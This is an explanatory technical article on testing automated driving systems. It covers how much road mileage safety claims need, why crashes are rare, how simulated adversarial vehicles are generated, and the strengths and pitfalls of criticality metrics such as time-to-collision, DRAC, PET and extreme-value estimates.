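# Generating rare, dangerous traffic encounters to test automated driving

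## Why dangerous encounters have to be generated

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving in place of a human. Robotaxi companies now run such systems on public roads in several American and Chinese cities. Dangerous situations are so rare in ordinary traffic that developers cannot rely on it alone to learn how an ADS handles them. Researchers therefore create these situations, mostly in simulation, and often by making another simulated vehicle drive badly.

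### A car cuts in

In a motorway cut-in, an ADS is driving in the middle lane when a slower car in the next lane pulls into the gap ahead. The car that the ADS drives is called the ego vehicle. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides an ADS into perception, planning and control. Perception locates the surrounding objects, planning chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed, and control steers and brakes. A cut-in mostly tests planning, because the ego vehicle can brake, change lanes or carry on. If the tester chooses the other car's behaviour to endanger the ego vehicle, that car is called an adversary.

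A scenario describes the road, the road users, their starting states and what they do over a stretch of time. "A car cuts in 10 to 40 metres ahead, travelling up to 15 metres per second slower than the ego vehicle" is a logical scenario, a type of scenario with ranges for its parameters. Fixing every parameter gives a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run. Small changes in the parameters can determine whether braking prevents a crash. Suppose the other car is 8 metres per second slower and the ego vehicle takes one second to start braking. If the gap is 18 metres at first, 10 metres are left when braking starts, and the ego vehicle can avoid a crash by decelerating at 3.2 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking. If the gap is 10 metres at first, only 2 metres are left, and the ego vehicle would need to decelerate at 16 metres per second squared, more than a road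 car's tyres can deliver.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a cut-in test with two parameters, the relative speed and the distance between the cars. They took the distribution of both from 11,701 cut-ins in Argoverse 2, a collection of recorded traffic. Their simulated car changes lane at constant speed along a fixed curve. This leaves out much of what drivers do, such as hesitating, braking afterwards or turning back, but it keeps the parameter space small enough to cover cell by cell.

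The ego vehicle's actions also have to change what happens next, which requires closed-loop simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes closed-loop use of a driving model, in which the model receives new observations at every step and reacts to them, from open-loop use, in which it produces one fixed path from an initial observation. Closed-loop simulation is hard to arrange because popular simulators move the surrounding traffic by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. A replayed car cannot react, so if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the driver in the recording did, the replayed car behind may run into it, and that crash is not evidence about the planner.

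### What road miles can show

The obvious alternative to generating dangerous encounters is to drive a lot and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American policy research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving this would take.

Their most generous case is a test in which nobody dies. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)^n, which is very nearly e^(−λn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below λ, the tester needs a run so long that a fleet with rate λ would have had only a 1 − C chance of getting through it cleanly. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

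n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, a rate λ of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive n ≈ 3.0/λ, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is a floor. By the same reasoning, a single death during the test pushes the distance to roughly 435 million miles. And a clean run shows only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. To measure its death rate, or to show that it is better, takes billions of miles, though injuries and crashes are common enough to need far fewer:

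| What the driving is to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failure observed | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it is about this high | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

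In 2016 most of these distances looked out of reach. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. But Waymo, which grew out of that project and is now the largest driverless operator, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total was more than 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet is adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

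The total is now almost exactly the 275 million miles in the table's top left cell, but it does not settle the question of deaths. That distance is enough only if there have been no deaths, and it was calculated from a national death rate that includes motorcycles, lorries and rural highways. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately and considers its mileage too low to detect a significant difference in them.

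The case is much stronger for injuries. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were down 95%, to about 3 when 58 would be expected at the human rate. The company takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's cars therefore seem to have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets of the five metropolitan areas where they have mostly driven. The advantage varies by type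 of crash. They had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where 404 would be expected from the benchmark, and 88 in front-to-rear collisions, where 169 would be expected.

That conclusion does not cover freeways, which Waymo leaves out of the comparison because it has too few miles on them. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May, but its cars had continued to enter construction zones. According to Waymo, nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so these events would not have appeared in a crash rate even if the comparison had covered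 freeways.

The 271 million miles also combine driving by every software release that Waymo has put on the road. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the old miles. Waymo defends pooling on the grounds that it is customary in vehicle safety research, that splitting the record would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles dominate the total. These are good reasons to use the pooled record to judge whether the programme as a whole has reduced injuries, but weaker reasons to use it to judge whether next month's release is safe.

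A new software release shares most of its behaviour with the old one, but how much of the old version's safety record carries over depends on what the engineers changed. If none of it did, the fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that the new version is no worse than human drivers, whose benchmark is 0.21 such crashes per million miles. That is roughly a month's driving at the current pace. Showing the same for deaths would take well over a year, by which time there will probably be a newer release. In either case, the fleet drives these miles only after the release, with passengers aboard. Waymo therefore judges each release by a safety case, a structured argument with test evidence that the system is safe enough, and uses the mileage as a check afterwards.

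### The curse of rarity

Simulated miles are much cheaper than road miles. In February 2026, Waymo reported billions of miles driven in simulation and nearly 200 million on the road. But in a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic faithfully, dangerous encounters are as rare as they are on real roads. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) calculate from American figures for 2018 that drivers covered 480,000 miles for each crash recorded by police and 96 million for each fatal crash. They point out that this rarity makes testing extremely slow even in simulation.

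Liu and Feng (2024) named the problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Dangerous events are so improbable, and weather, roads and other people's behaviour vary so much, that most of the available data contain very little information about these events. This makes both testing and learning harder.

Rare crashes make testing difficult because the precision of a crash-rate estimate depends on how many crashes the tester observes. With x crashes, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires about 96 crashes. An ADS that crashes half as often therefore needs twice as many test miles to reach the same margin.

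When safety-critical moments are rare, the training signal is noisy. A neural network learns by repeatedly estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters, as an average over a batch of examples. Suppose that only safety-critical moments carry information about avoiding crashes, and that ordinary moments contribute nothing on average but still add random variation. Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary moment to zero. Both have the same expected value, but if safety-critical moments make up a share of 10⁻ʳ of the data, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 10ʳ times as large. If one moment in a million is safety-critical, the usual method therefore needs about a million times as many examples for the same precision.

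The proof of that factor assumes that the typical size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether the moment is critical. Liu and Feng argue that this holds approximately at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random, so the million is better read as a rough scale than as a forecast for any given system. Discarding ordinary moments, as they propose, removes noise, but the critical moments still have to be obtained. In an earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) note that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, because it has to learn from successes and not only from penalties. For the cut-in, that means including both runs in which the braking was just sufficient and runs in which it was not.

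Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testers should check basic competence broadly instead of testing only extreme cases. This is a good reason not to test only against reckless adversaries, but ordinary driving is still an inefficient test because crashes in ordinary-looking traffic are rare among millions of uneventful miles.

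### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Researchers generate dangerous encounters for two purposes, which the literature often mixes. One is to find failures, such as a cut-in that makes the ego vehicle being tested crash. The other is to estimate how often failures occur, such as how many crashes cut-ins will cause per million miles.

The two aims differ mathematically in whether the tester can choose the distribution of scenarios. Ding and colleagues define generation as a search for the distribution p_θ that maximises the expected value of g(F(x)), where x is a scenario, F is the ADS and g is a measure of risk. The tester may pick any θ that produces danger, and the formula doesn't require the scenarios to reflect real traffic. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), an early statement of the other aim, holds the distribution fixed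 and estimates the probability, under standard traffic conditions, that a safety measure f(X) falls below a threshold. This measure is the smallest time-to-collision during a run, meaning the time left until two road users would collide if they kept moving as a simple model predicts. The paper uses a probability because "correct" driving is so hard to define. For example, an ego vehicle may be right to break a rule by running a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it.

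Suppose a search tries 1,000 cut-ins and 300 end in a crash. The 30% depends on which cut-ins the search tried, so it isn't a crash rate for real driving. If all 300 crashes involve gaps under 8 metres at high closing speed, their importance depends on how often people cut in like that. The search would return the same 300 crashes whether such cut-ins happened once in ten million miles, which many regulators would tolerate, or once in ten thousand, which would be a disaster.

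Liu and colleagues use a separate test for each purpose. Their Driver Licensing Test samples high-risk cut-ins more densely, runs each case three times and counts a single collision as a failure. Their Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate over whole trips using importance sampling, which means testing under a more dangerous distribution and reweighting the results to recover the ordinary rate. In simulation, they ran both tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS. The system failed at least six of the 14 scenario types and crashed about 3 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The rate test also exposed a fault nobody was looking for: the system could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. Estimating a crash rate can therefore reveal failures too, but testers who search for failures can't calculate a frequency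 from the results unless they also know how likely each scenario is in ordinary traffic.

### Three families of generators

Ding and colleagues sort generators by the information they use, into data-driven, adversarial and knowledge-based methods. Later authors have largely kept the division.

A data-driven generator works only from recorded traffic. It might replay a recorded cut-in, randomly change its speeds and distances, or learn the distribution of many recorded cut-ins and sample new ones. The resulting scenarios tend to be realistic, but also as safe as real driving. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that recordings contain so few risky scenarios that it is hard to train a generative model to produce them.

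Adversarial generators run the ADS during generation and use its performance as feedback. Some choose only the adversary's starting position and speed, or its whole path in advance, which keeps the search small. Others train a policy that controls the adversary step by step, so it can respond when the ego vehicle brakes or swerves. These methods produce dangerous encounters efficiently, but the encounters are not always useful. Chen and colleagues warn that if the adversary's reward is simply the opposite of the ego vehicle's, the surrounding cars may learn to rush at it and cause a crash, which few real drivers do. Ding and colleagues add that such methods tend to concentrate on a small set of scenarios.

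Knowledge-based generators draw on traffic rules, physics, accident statistics or expert judgement. An engineer may write the cut-in by hand and have the lane change start when the ego vehicle comes within a set distance. Knowledge can also constrain a search, so that the generator maximises risk only among scenarios in which, for example, vehicles do not overlap and each follows the direction of its lane. According to *BridgeGen* (2023), expert rules give good coverage of the situations a vehicle may meet but can be inefficient at producing dangerous ones.

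The boundaries between these families are loose. Ding and colleagues themselves classify one method as "adversarial" even though it searches for dangerous trajectories inside a model learned from recordings. *KG-ASG* (2026), which uses knowledge about real collisions to guide an adversary, keeps the data-driven and adversary-driven groups but adds a third group for methods guided by a generative or foundation model. Most recent generators combine techniques from more than one family, so the labels are more useful for identifying where a scenario's danger and realism came from than for sorting papers. In any family, a generator that searches for danger needs the risk measure g, and a badly chosen g leads it to encounters that are trivial for the ADS or too improbable to matter.

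## Measuring how dangerous an encounter is

Engineers call risk measures such as g criticality metrics. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) compares 43 of them. Many come from studies of human drivers in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers began to observe near misses because crashes at any one place were too rare to analyse.

### From one moment to a whole scenario

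Westhofen and colleagues define criticality as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". Risk includes the probability of an accident and its severity. Each practical metric computes only a simpler quantity that should rise or fall with criticality, such as the time left before a collision or the braking needed to prevent one.

Some metrics apply to a scene, which is the position, speed and direction of every road user at a single instant. Most of these metrics rely on a motion model to predict what each road user will do next, because any collision would usually happen later. Other metrics give one number for an entire scenario. A tester can turn any scene metric into a scenario metric by computing it at every time step and taking the minimum, maximum, average or sum.

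Most scene metrics compare only two road users at a time, so the tester also has to combine the values from different pairs. A tester would normally take the worst value among the pairs that include the ego vehicle, or among all pairs when looking for dangerous moments in a recording of a junction. Westhofen and colleagues do not think any one way of combining values over time is best in general, and they call for experiments to compare the options.

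### The main formulas

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at v₁ = 25 m/s (90 km/h) behind a car driving at v₂ = 15 m/s, with a gap of d = 30 m between their bumpers.

Time-to-collision (TTC), which Hayward introduced in 1972, is infinite if the motion model predicts no contact. If both cars hold their speed:

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂) when v₁ > v₂, and otherwise ∞

The gap is closing at 10 m/s, so TTC is 3 seconds.

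If the lead car is braking at a rate b, the gap after t seconds is d − (v₁ − v₂)t − ½bt². Setting this to zero and solving for t gives a TTC with acceleration:

TTC = (−(v₁ − v₂) + √((v₁ − v₂)² + 2bd)) / b

With the lead car braking at 4 m/s², TTC falls to about 2.1 seconds. The formula holds only if the lead car is still moving at contact, and here it is, because it needs 3.75 seconds to stop. If the ego vehicle is also changing speed, b becomes the ego vehicle's acceleration minus the lead car's.

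Both versions of TTC measure how soon a crash would come, but not how hard it would be to prevent. For that, engineers use the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), the constant braking with which the ego vehicle would just match the lead car's speed as the gap reaches zero:

DRAC = (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d)

In the example, the DRAC is 100/60, or 1.67 m/s², which is gentle braking. If the lead car brakes at 4 m/s² to a stop, it travels another 28.1 metres. The ego vehicle then has 58.1 metres to stop from 25 m/s, and needs to brake at 25²/(2 × 58.1), or about 5.4 m/s². A common shortcut adds the lead car's braking to the DRAC. This gives 5.67 m/s², which is slightly too high because it treats the lead car as reversing after it stops. The lead car's braking therefore cuts TTC by less than a third but more than triples the deceleration the ego vehicle needs.

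Time-to-brake is the longest the ego vehicle can wait and still avoid the crash by braking as hard as it can. If B is its hardest braking and the lead car holds its speed:

TTB = TTC − (v₁ − v₂) / (2B)

With B at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle can wait 2.4 seconds, or only 0.8 seconds if the lead car is braking to a stop. According to Westhofen and colleagues, researchers have used a danger threshold of 1 second, based on human reaction times, while people in one study experienced 0.6 seconds as critical. The 0.8 seconds in the braking case falls between these two values.

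Time headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the place where the lead car is now:

THW = d / v₁

It is 1.2 seconds here, whatever the lead car is doing.

Worst-case TTC considers every path that each road user could physically take, rather than assuming they keep driving as they are, and returns the time to the earliest possible collision. If the ego vehicle could accelerate, and the lead car brake, at up to 8 m/s², they could collide after 1.4 seconds. No ordinary car accelerates that hard, but the metric is meant to overestimate danger rather than underestimate it.

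| Metric | Lead car holds 15 m/s | Lead car brakes at 4 m/s² to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| TTC at constant speeds | 3.0 s | 3.0 s when braking begins |
| TTC with acceleration | 3.0 s | 2.1 s |
| Required deceleration | 1.67 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² |
| Time-to-brake, with 8 m/s² available | 2.4 s | 0.8 s |
| Time headway | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Worst-case TTC, with changes of up to 8 m/s² | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |

Post-encroachment time (PET) is for crossing paths. It needs no motion model, because the tester computes it after the event from the conflict area, the patch of road that both vehicles drive over:

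PET = (time the second vehicle enters the area) − (time the first vehicle leaves it)

Two more metrics summarise TTC over a run. Time exposed TTC (TET) is the total time for which TTC is at or below a threshold τ. Time integrated TTC (TIT) also counts how far below the threshold it falls:

TIT = ∫ (τ − TTC(t)) dt, taken over the moments when TTC(t) ≤ τ

In one example, the lead car holds 15 m/s and τ is 2 seconds. If the ego vehicle waits 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s², its smallest TTC is 1.4 seconds, TET is 1.9 seconds and TIT is 0.8 s². If it waits 2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², the smallest TTC is below 1 second and TIT rises to 1.4 s², but TET hardly changes, at 2.0 seconds, so a tester who used only TET would rate the two runs as nearly equal.

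All these metrics leave out severity. A TTC of 3 seconds can come before a bump at walking pace or an impact at motorway speed. The usual measure of severity is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the collision. For two cars of equal mass, it is about half the closing speed. Westhofen and colleagues reproduce a rule by Joksch, in which the probability of a death is roughly (delta-v / 31.74 m/s)⁴. For cars of equal mass, the rule gives a probability of about 1 in 1,600 at a closing speed of 10 m/s and 1 in 20 at 30 m/s.

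### Where TTC fails

TTC works reasonably well when one car is catching up with another, but it fails when a car is following too closely at the same speed. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s with a gap of 5 metres, the closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero. If the lead car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle takes one second to respond, the gap shrinks to 1 metre and is closing at 8 m/s. Even if the ego vehicle then brakes equally hard, the closing speed stays at 8 m/s and the cars collide about an eighth of a second later. TTC drops once the lead car starts braking, but too late for the ego vehicle to avoid the collision.

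Other metrics show the danger beforehand. Time headway, which regulators in several countries use as the basis for following-distance advice and fines, is 0.2 seconds. Worst-case TTC is 0.8 seconds.

TTC can miss collisions at junctions, because the simplest motion models treat each car as a point, and two points collide only if they reach the same place at exactly the same time. Suppose two cars approach a junction at right angles, both at 10 m/s, and one reaches the crossing point half a second before the other. The point model gives an infinite TTC, but the cars will collide, because a car 4.5 metres long needs 0.65 seconds to clear the other car's 2-metre-wide path.

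Modelling the cars as rectangles fixes that case, but not the near miss. If the second car arrives 0.8 seconds after the first, it misses by 0.15 seconds. TTC is infinite throughout, as it would be if the junction were empty. PET is 0.15 seconds, which is very close, but the tester knows it only afterwards. A predictive version of PET estimates the same time gap from the cars' current motion, so it is available during the encounter.

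TTC can also signal the greatest danger when the danger has almost passed. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two cars merging at a junction, one of which slowed to let the other through. As it slowed, two newer versions of TTC that account for sideways movement kept falling, to 1.4 and 1.6 seconds, then jumped to infinity once the predicted paths no longer met. At the lowest point, a relative acceleration of 0.07 m/s² would have been enough to avoid contact.

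### Do near misses predict crashes?

The metrics described so far are geometric, and whether a low TTC means that a crash is likely has to be tested empirically. The evidence is weaker than the popularity of these metrics suggests. For many of the 43 metrics, Westhofen and colleagues found no published evidence about reliability or validity and relied on expert judgement instead.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *Simulating the Unseen* that researchers have no consensus on which TTC values between about 1.0 and 2.5 seconds indicate danger, since many encounters with a TTC under 1.5 seconds end safely. They trust such metrics to rank encounters by severity but not to measure the risk of any single one. The worked example supports this. Its TTC of 2.1 seconds went with a required deceleration of 5.4 m/s², but a car 21 metres from another and closing at a constant 10 m/s has the same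 TTC and needs less than half as much braking.

Cheng and colleagues tested how well the metrics rank real events, using 658 reconstructed crashes from a Chinese database and about 40,000 crash-free encounters recorded in Germany, China and the United States. For each metric they computed the AUROC, the chance that the metric rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen crash-free encounter. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect metric 1. Averaged over the last three seconds, TTC and DRAC both scored 0.684. Three seconds before impact, they scored between 0.57 and 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

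Much of this weakness seems to arise because ordinary TTC is calculated along only one direction. A tenth of a second before impact, it carried only 31% of the available information about whether a crash would follow, while a two-dimensional version carried 97%. But two seconds before impact, when a warning would be more useful, even the two-dimensional version carried only 16%.

The metric that Cheng and colleagues propose, evasive acceleration, does better. It is the smallest constant change in the two road users' relative motion, in any direction, that would keep them from touching:

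EA = min ‖a‖ such that r(s) + ½as² never enters the collision region

Here r(s) is the predicted position of one road user relative to the other after s seconds, and a is the added relative acceleration. Evasive acceleration averaged 0.889 on the same test, compared with 0.829 for the best earlier metric. When thresholds were set so that about 1% of harmless encounters would trigger an alarm, the median warning from evasive acceleration came 1.2 seconds before the crash, compared with 0.4 seconds for TTC.

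The differences are large, but the test favours the new metric in some ways. Its designers also ran the comparison, and all the crashes came from a single database while most of the harmless encounters came from elsewhere, so the differences may partly reflect the data. The formula also treats movement in every direction as equally easy. In the car-following example, moving sideways by a car's width within 3 seconds takes only about 0.4 m/s², so the evasive acceleration would be no higher than that, even with a concrete barrier on one side and a lorry on the other. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the metric ignores road layout and severity and covers only pairs of road users.

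### Hard braking and crash records

Other evidence comes from studying places instead of encounters. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared counts of hard-braking events recorded by Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on individual road segments in California and Virginia. They allowed for traffic volume, road type, ramps and changes in the number of lanes. Eighteen times as many segments had hard braking as had recorded crashes, so the braking data cover far more of the network.

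Segments with more hard braking had more crashes, and the association was statistically significant in both states. But it was much stronger in Virginia than in California, so the relationship found in one state can't be used to estimate crash rates from braking counts in the other. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such models, ten times as much hard braking is associated with about 70% more crashes in Virginia and 5% more in California.

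The association between hard braking and crashes probably reflects conditions like those on the worst Californian freeway segment in the data. That segment lies between two ramps where US-101 meets US-880, and drivers join and leave at speed within about 100 metres. Its hard-braking rate was more than 70 times the average for Californian freeways, and it had over 80 crashes in ten years. These figures could help someone decide which junction to rebuild, but they are little help in judging a single encounter, because the study never checked whether any particular braking event nearly ended in a crash. The braking data also came from one recent month and the crashes from earlier years, so the comparison can only capture things that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits.

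The study cites two conditions for using near misses in place of crashes: both should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. It tests the correlation, but similar causes are harder to establish and, for an ADS, doubtful. A human driver who follows too closely has many near misses for each crash, but an ADS that fails to detect a stationary lorry may drive into it without ever having had a near miss of that kind.

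### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Some researchers estimate the probability of a crash from near misses alone. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Songchitruksa and Tarko applied it to crash estimation in 2006.

The method starts by flipping the sign of TTC, so that larger values mean more danger and a crash corresponds to zero. Analysts then choose one of two ways to pick out the extremes. With block maxima, they divide the data into blocks of time, keep the most dangerous value in each and fit a generalised extreme value distribution. With peaks over threshold, they keep every value beyond a threshold u and fit a generalised Pareto distribution. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning Based Microsimulation*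 (2026) takes the second route and reads the crash probability off the tail of the fitted curve. If X is the negated TTC, the chance that an encounter already past the threshold goes at least y further is:

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how spread out the extremes are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. The estimated crash rate is very sensitive to ξ. With a TTC threshold of 1.5 seconds and a σ of 0.3 seconds, about 1 in 150 of the encounters past the threshold would be a crash if ξ is close to zero. If ξ is 0.1, it would be 1 in 58. If ξ is −0.1, it would be about 1 in 1,000, and at −0.2 the tail stops exactly at zero, so crashes would be impossible. Telling these values apart requires data on the closest near misses, which are the rarest. This is why Li, Cao and colleagues object that the method rests on strong assumptions about the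 tail that are hard to verify.

*Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold approach* (2025) warns that choosing the threshold subjectively can bias the result, and proposes estimating it together with the model's other parameters. One version of that model gave better crash estimates than four others, but the test covered only three signalised intersections in Surrey, British Columbia.

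Block maxima don't require a threshold, but the analyst still has to choose the block length. Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, used 20-second blocks because each recording in Waymo's public dataset is that long. They judged their models mainly by their fit to the near misses, which doesn't show that the extrapolated crash rate is right. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, modelled 28 sites along a Miami boulevard and reported good predictive accuracy. But they define "crash occurrence risk" as the probability that TTC falls below a critical threshold, so this accuracy is evidence about severe near misses and only indirectly about crashes.

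Extreme value theory is therefore a reasonable way to compare two junctions, or two releases of the same software, as long as the tail of the distribution has a similar shape in both. Its estimates of absolute crash rates need to be checked against real crashes, and a new ADS has had few of those.

Generated tests pose a further difficulty because the method assumes that the near misses are a fair sample of some stable process. An adversary that deliberately steers towards the ego vehicle can produce as many near misses as the tester wants, so a tail fitted to them reflects the adversary's behaviour as much as the ADS's.

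### Metrics learned from driving data

Since the fixed formulas depend so heavily on their motion models, several groups have tried to learn risk from data instead. An early example is *PRISMA* (2023), a method for deriving metrics that use the current situation to estimate the probability of a crash, or some other event, in the near future. The likely behaviour of road users comes from recorded traffic, without separate assumptions about drivers, so the metric can reflect local habits. The worked example covered only one vehicle following another.

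More recent metrics cover more kinds of encounter. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) presents a metric learned from large collections of ordinary driving. In rear-end, merging and crossing encounters, it was more accurate than existing metrics and gave earlier warnings. The factors that contributed most to a rise in risk were the direction in which the other road user was close, the state of the road surface and the motion over the past second, and ordinary TTC doesn't use the last two.

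Training a model on ordinary driving gets around the shortage of crashes, but the model's score then measures how unusual an encounter is, not how dangerous. It can recognise that two cars are unusually close for the circumstances, but it may miss the danger in places where drivers routinely follow at distances that leave no time to react. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) criticises the whole family of measures, from TTC to scores that flag unusual behaviour, because their values depend mainly on modelling assumptions and have not been calibrated directly against observed collisions.

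### Pedestrians and cyclists

The classic metrics work poorly for pedestrians because a pedestrian can stop or turn almost instantly, which soon makes a constant-velocity prediction wrong. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metric that predicts an area instead of a path. The area covers where the pedestrian could get to at a fast walk of 2.8 m/s, and is shifted slightly forward because people seldom turn around completely. The pedestrian counts as critical if this area overlaps the space the vehicle could occupy in the same period. Anyone on the road ahead within twice the braking distance also counts as critical.

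One test of the new metric used DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated crashes. When time-to-collision (TTC) marked a pedestrian as critical, it was right 99% of the time, but it found only 3% of the critical pedestrians. Time-to-accident, a related metric, found 97% of them, but over 90% of its alarms were false. The new metric found 45% and was right 96% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.57, compared with 0.39 for the best older metric, a set of safe-distance formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

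The new metric still misses more than half of the critical pedestrians, and even this result needs some caution. Gamerdinger and colleagues had no crash records showing which pedestrians were critical, so they computed the labels. One of their two labelling rules draws a circle around each pedestrian to show where they could walk, which is close to what the new metric does. The other combines three existing metrics, including TTC. A high score may partly mean that the metric matches its designers' own idea of danger. The detailed results also cover only pedestrians, although the metric is meant for cyclists too.

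The same study trained standard machine-learning models to predict the labels for every type of road user from features such as position, size, heading and relative velocity. The best model scored above 0.9, while the best fixed formula scored 0.35. Each model's decision threshold was chosen on the test data, which inflates the scores somewhat, and the models also learned from computed labels. Still, the results show that one model can replace several metrics that each work for only one type of encounter.

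### What a generator does with a metric

A search for dangerous scenarios uses the danger metric as its objective. The generator runs a scenario, computes the metric, changes the adversary's behaviour and keeps the changes that raise the danger score. A metric that is wrong in a few odd cases can be good enough for ordinary measurement, but it is a much bigger problem in a search, which tries thousands of scenarios and will find those cases if their danger scores are high.

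Westhofen and colleagues work through such a search for an unprotected left turn, in which the ego vehicle crosses the path of an oncoming car. The tester draws random values for two parameters, simulates each combination and computes its criticality. The tester then fits a regression model that predicts criticality from the parameters, and uses an optimiser to search for the worst combinations. The tester must choose the metric first, and Westhofen and colleagues reject TTC. In most of these left turns, a simple motion model predicts no collision for most of the run, so TTC would be infinite almost everywhere. The regression would then have no useful variation to fit, and the optimiser could not distinguish near misses from harmless runs.

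They also reject time-to-brake and the exposure metrics for the same reason, and they reject worst-case TTC because it cannot separate harmless passing from a close encounter. They keep PET, required acceleration and several estimates of collision probability. They chose these metrics by expert judgement and did not run the search with each metric to see what the search returned, but the argument about TTC follows directly from its definition.

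Where TTC is finite, minimising it can also favour mild encounters over dangerous ones. Suppose the ego vehicle is creeping forward in a queue, 1 metre from the next car and closing at 1 m/s. TTC is 1 second and the required deceleration is 0.5 m/s², which any planner can manage. If the ego vehicle is instead 30 metres from a car and closing at 20 m/s, TTC is 1.5 seconds and the required deceleration is 6.7 m/s², close to an emergency stop. A generator that minimises TTC would select the first encounter over the second.

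Maximising DRAC avoids this, but the gap is in the formula's denominator, so a very small gap can produce a very large value. An adversary that swerves in 1 metre ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower produces a DRAC of 50 m/s², several times what tyres can deliver. The search will favour such cases, where no braking could prevent a crash and the result is therefore no test of the planner's braking. Capping the metric at the ego vehicle's maximum deceleration removes the reward for exceeding that limit, but it also gives all the impossible cases the same score.

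Metrics based on the ego vehicle's own reactions, such as hard braking or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), can overstate or understate danger. An overcautious planner that brakes for shadows is scored as if it were in constant danger. A planner that fails to notice the adversary doesn't brake at all, so the worst failure in the search could be scored as the safest encounter. These metrics need at least a separate check for collisions.

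The method of combining values can be just as misleading. If the objective is the worst value among all pairs of road users, the generator can score well by crashing two background cars into each other while the ego vehicle drives past. If the objective is TET, a long run with many gentle approaches can outscore a short one with a single emergency stop, unless the tester divides by the duration. If the objective is the minimum TTC, one faulty simulation frame can determine the score for the whole run.

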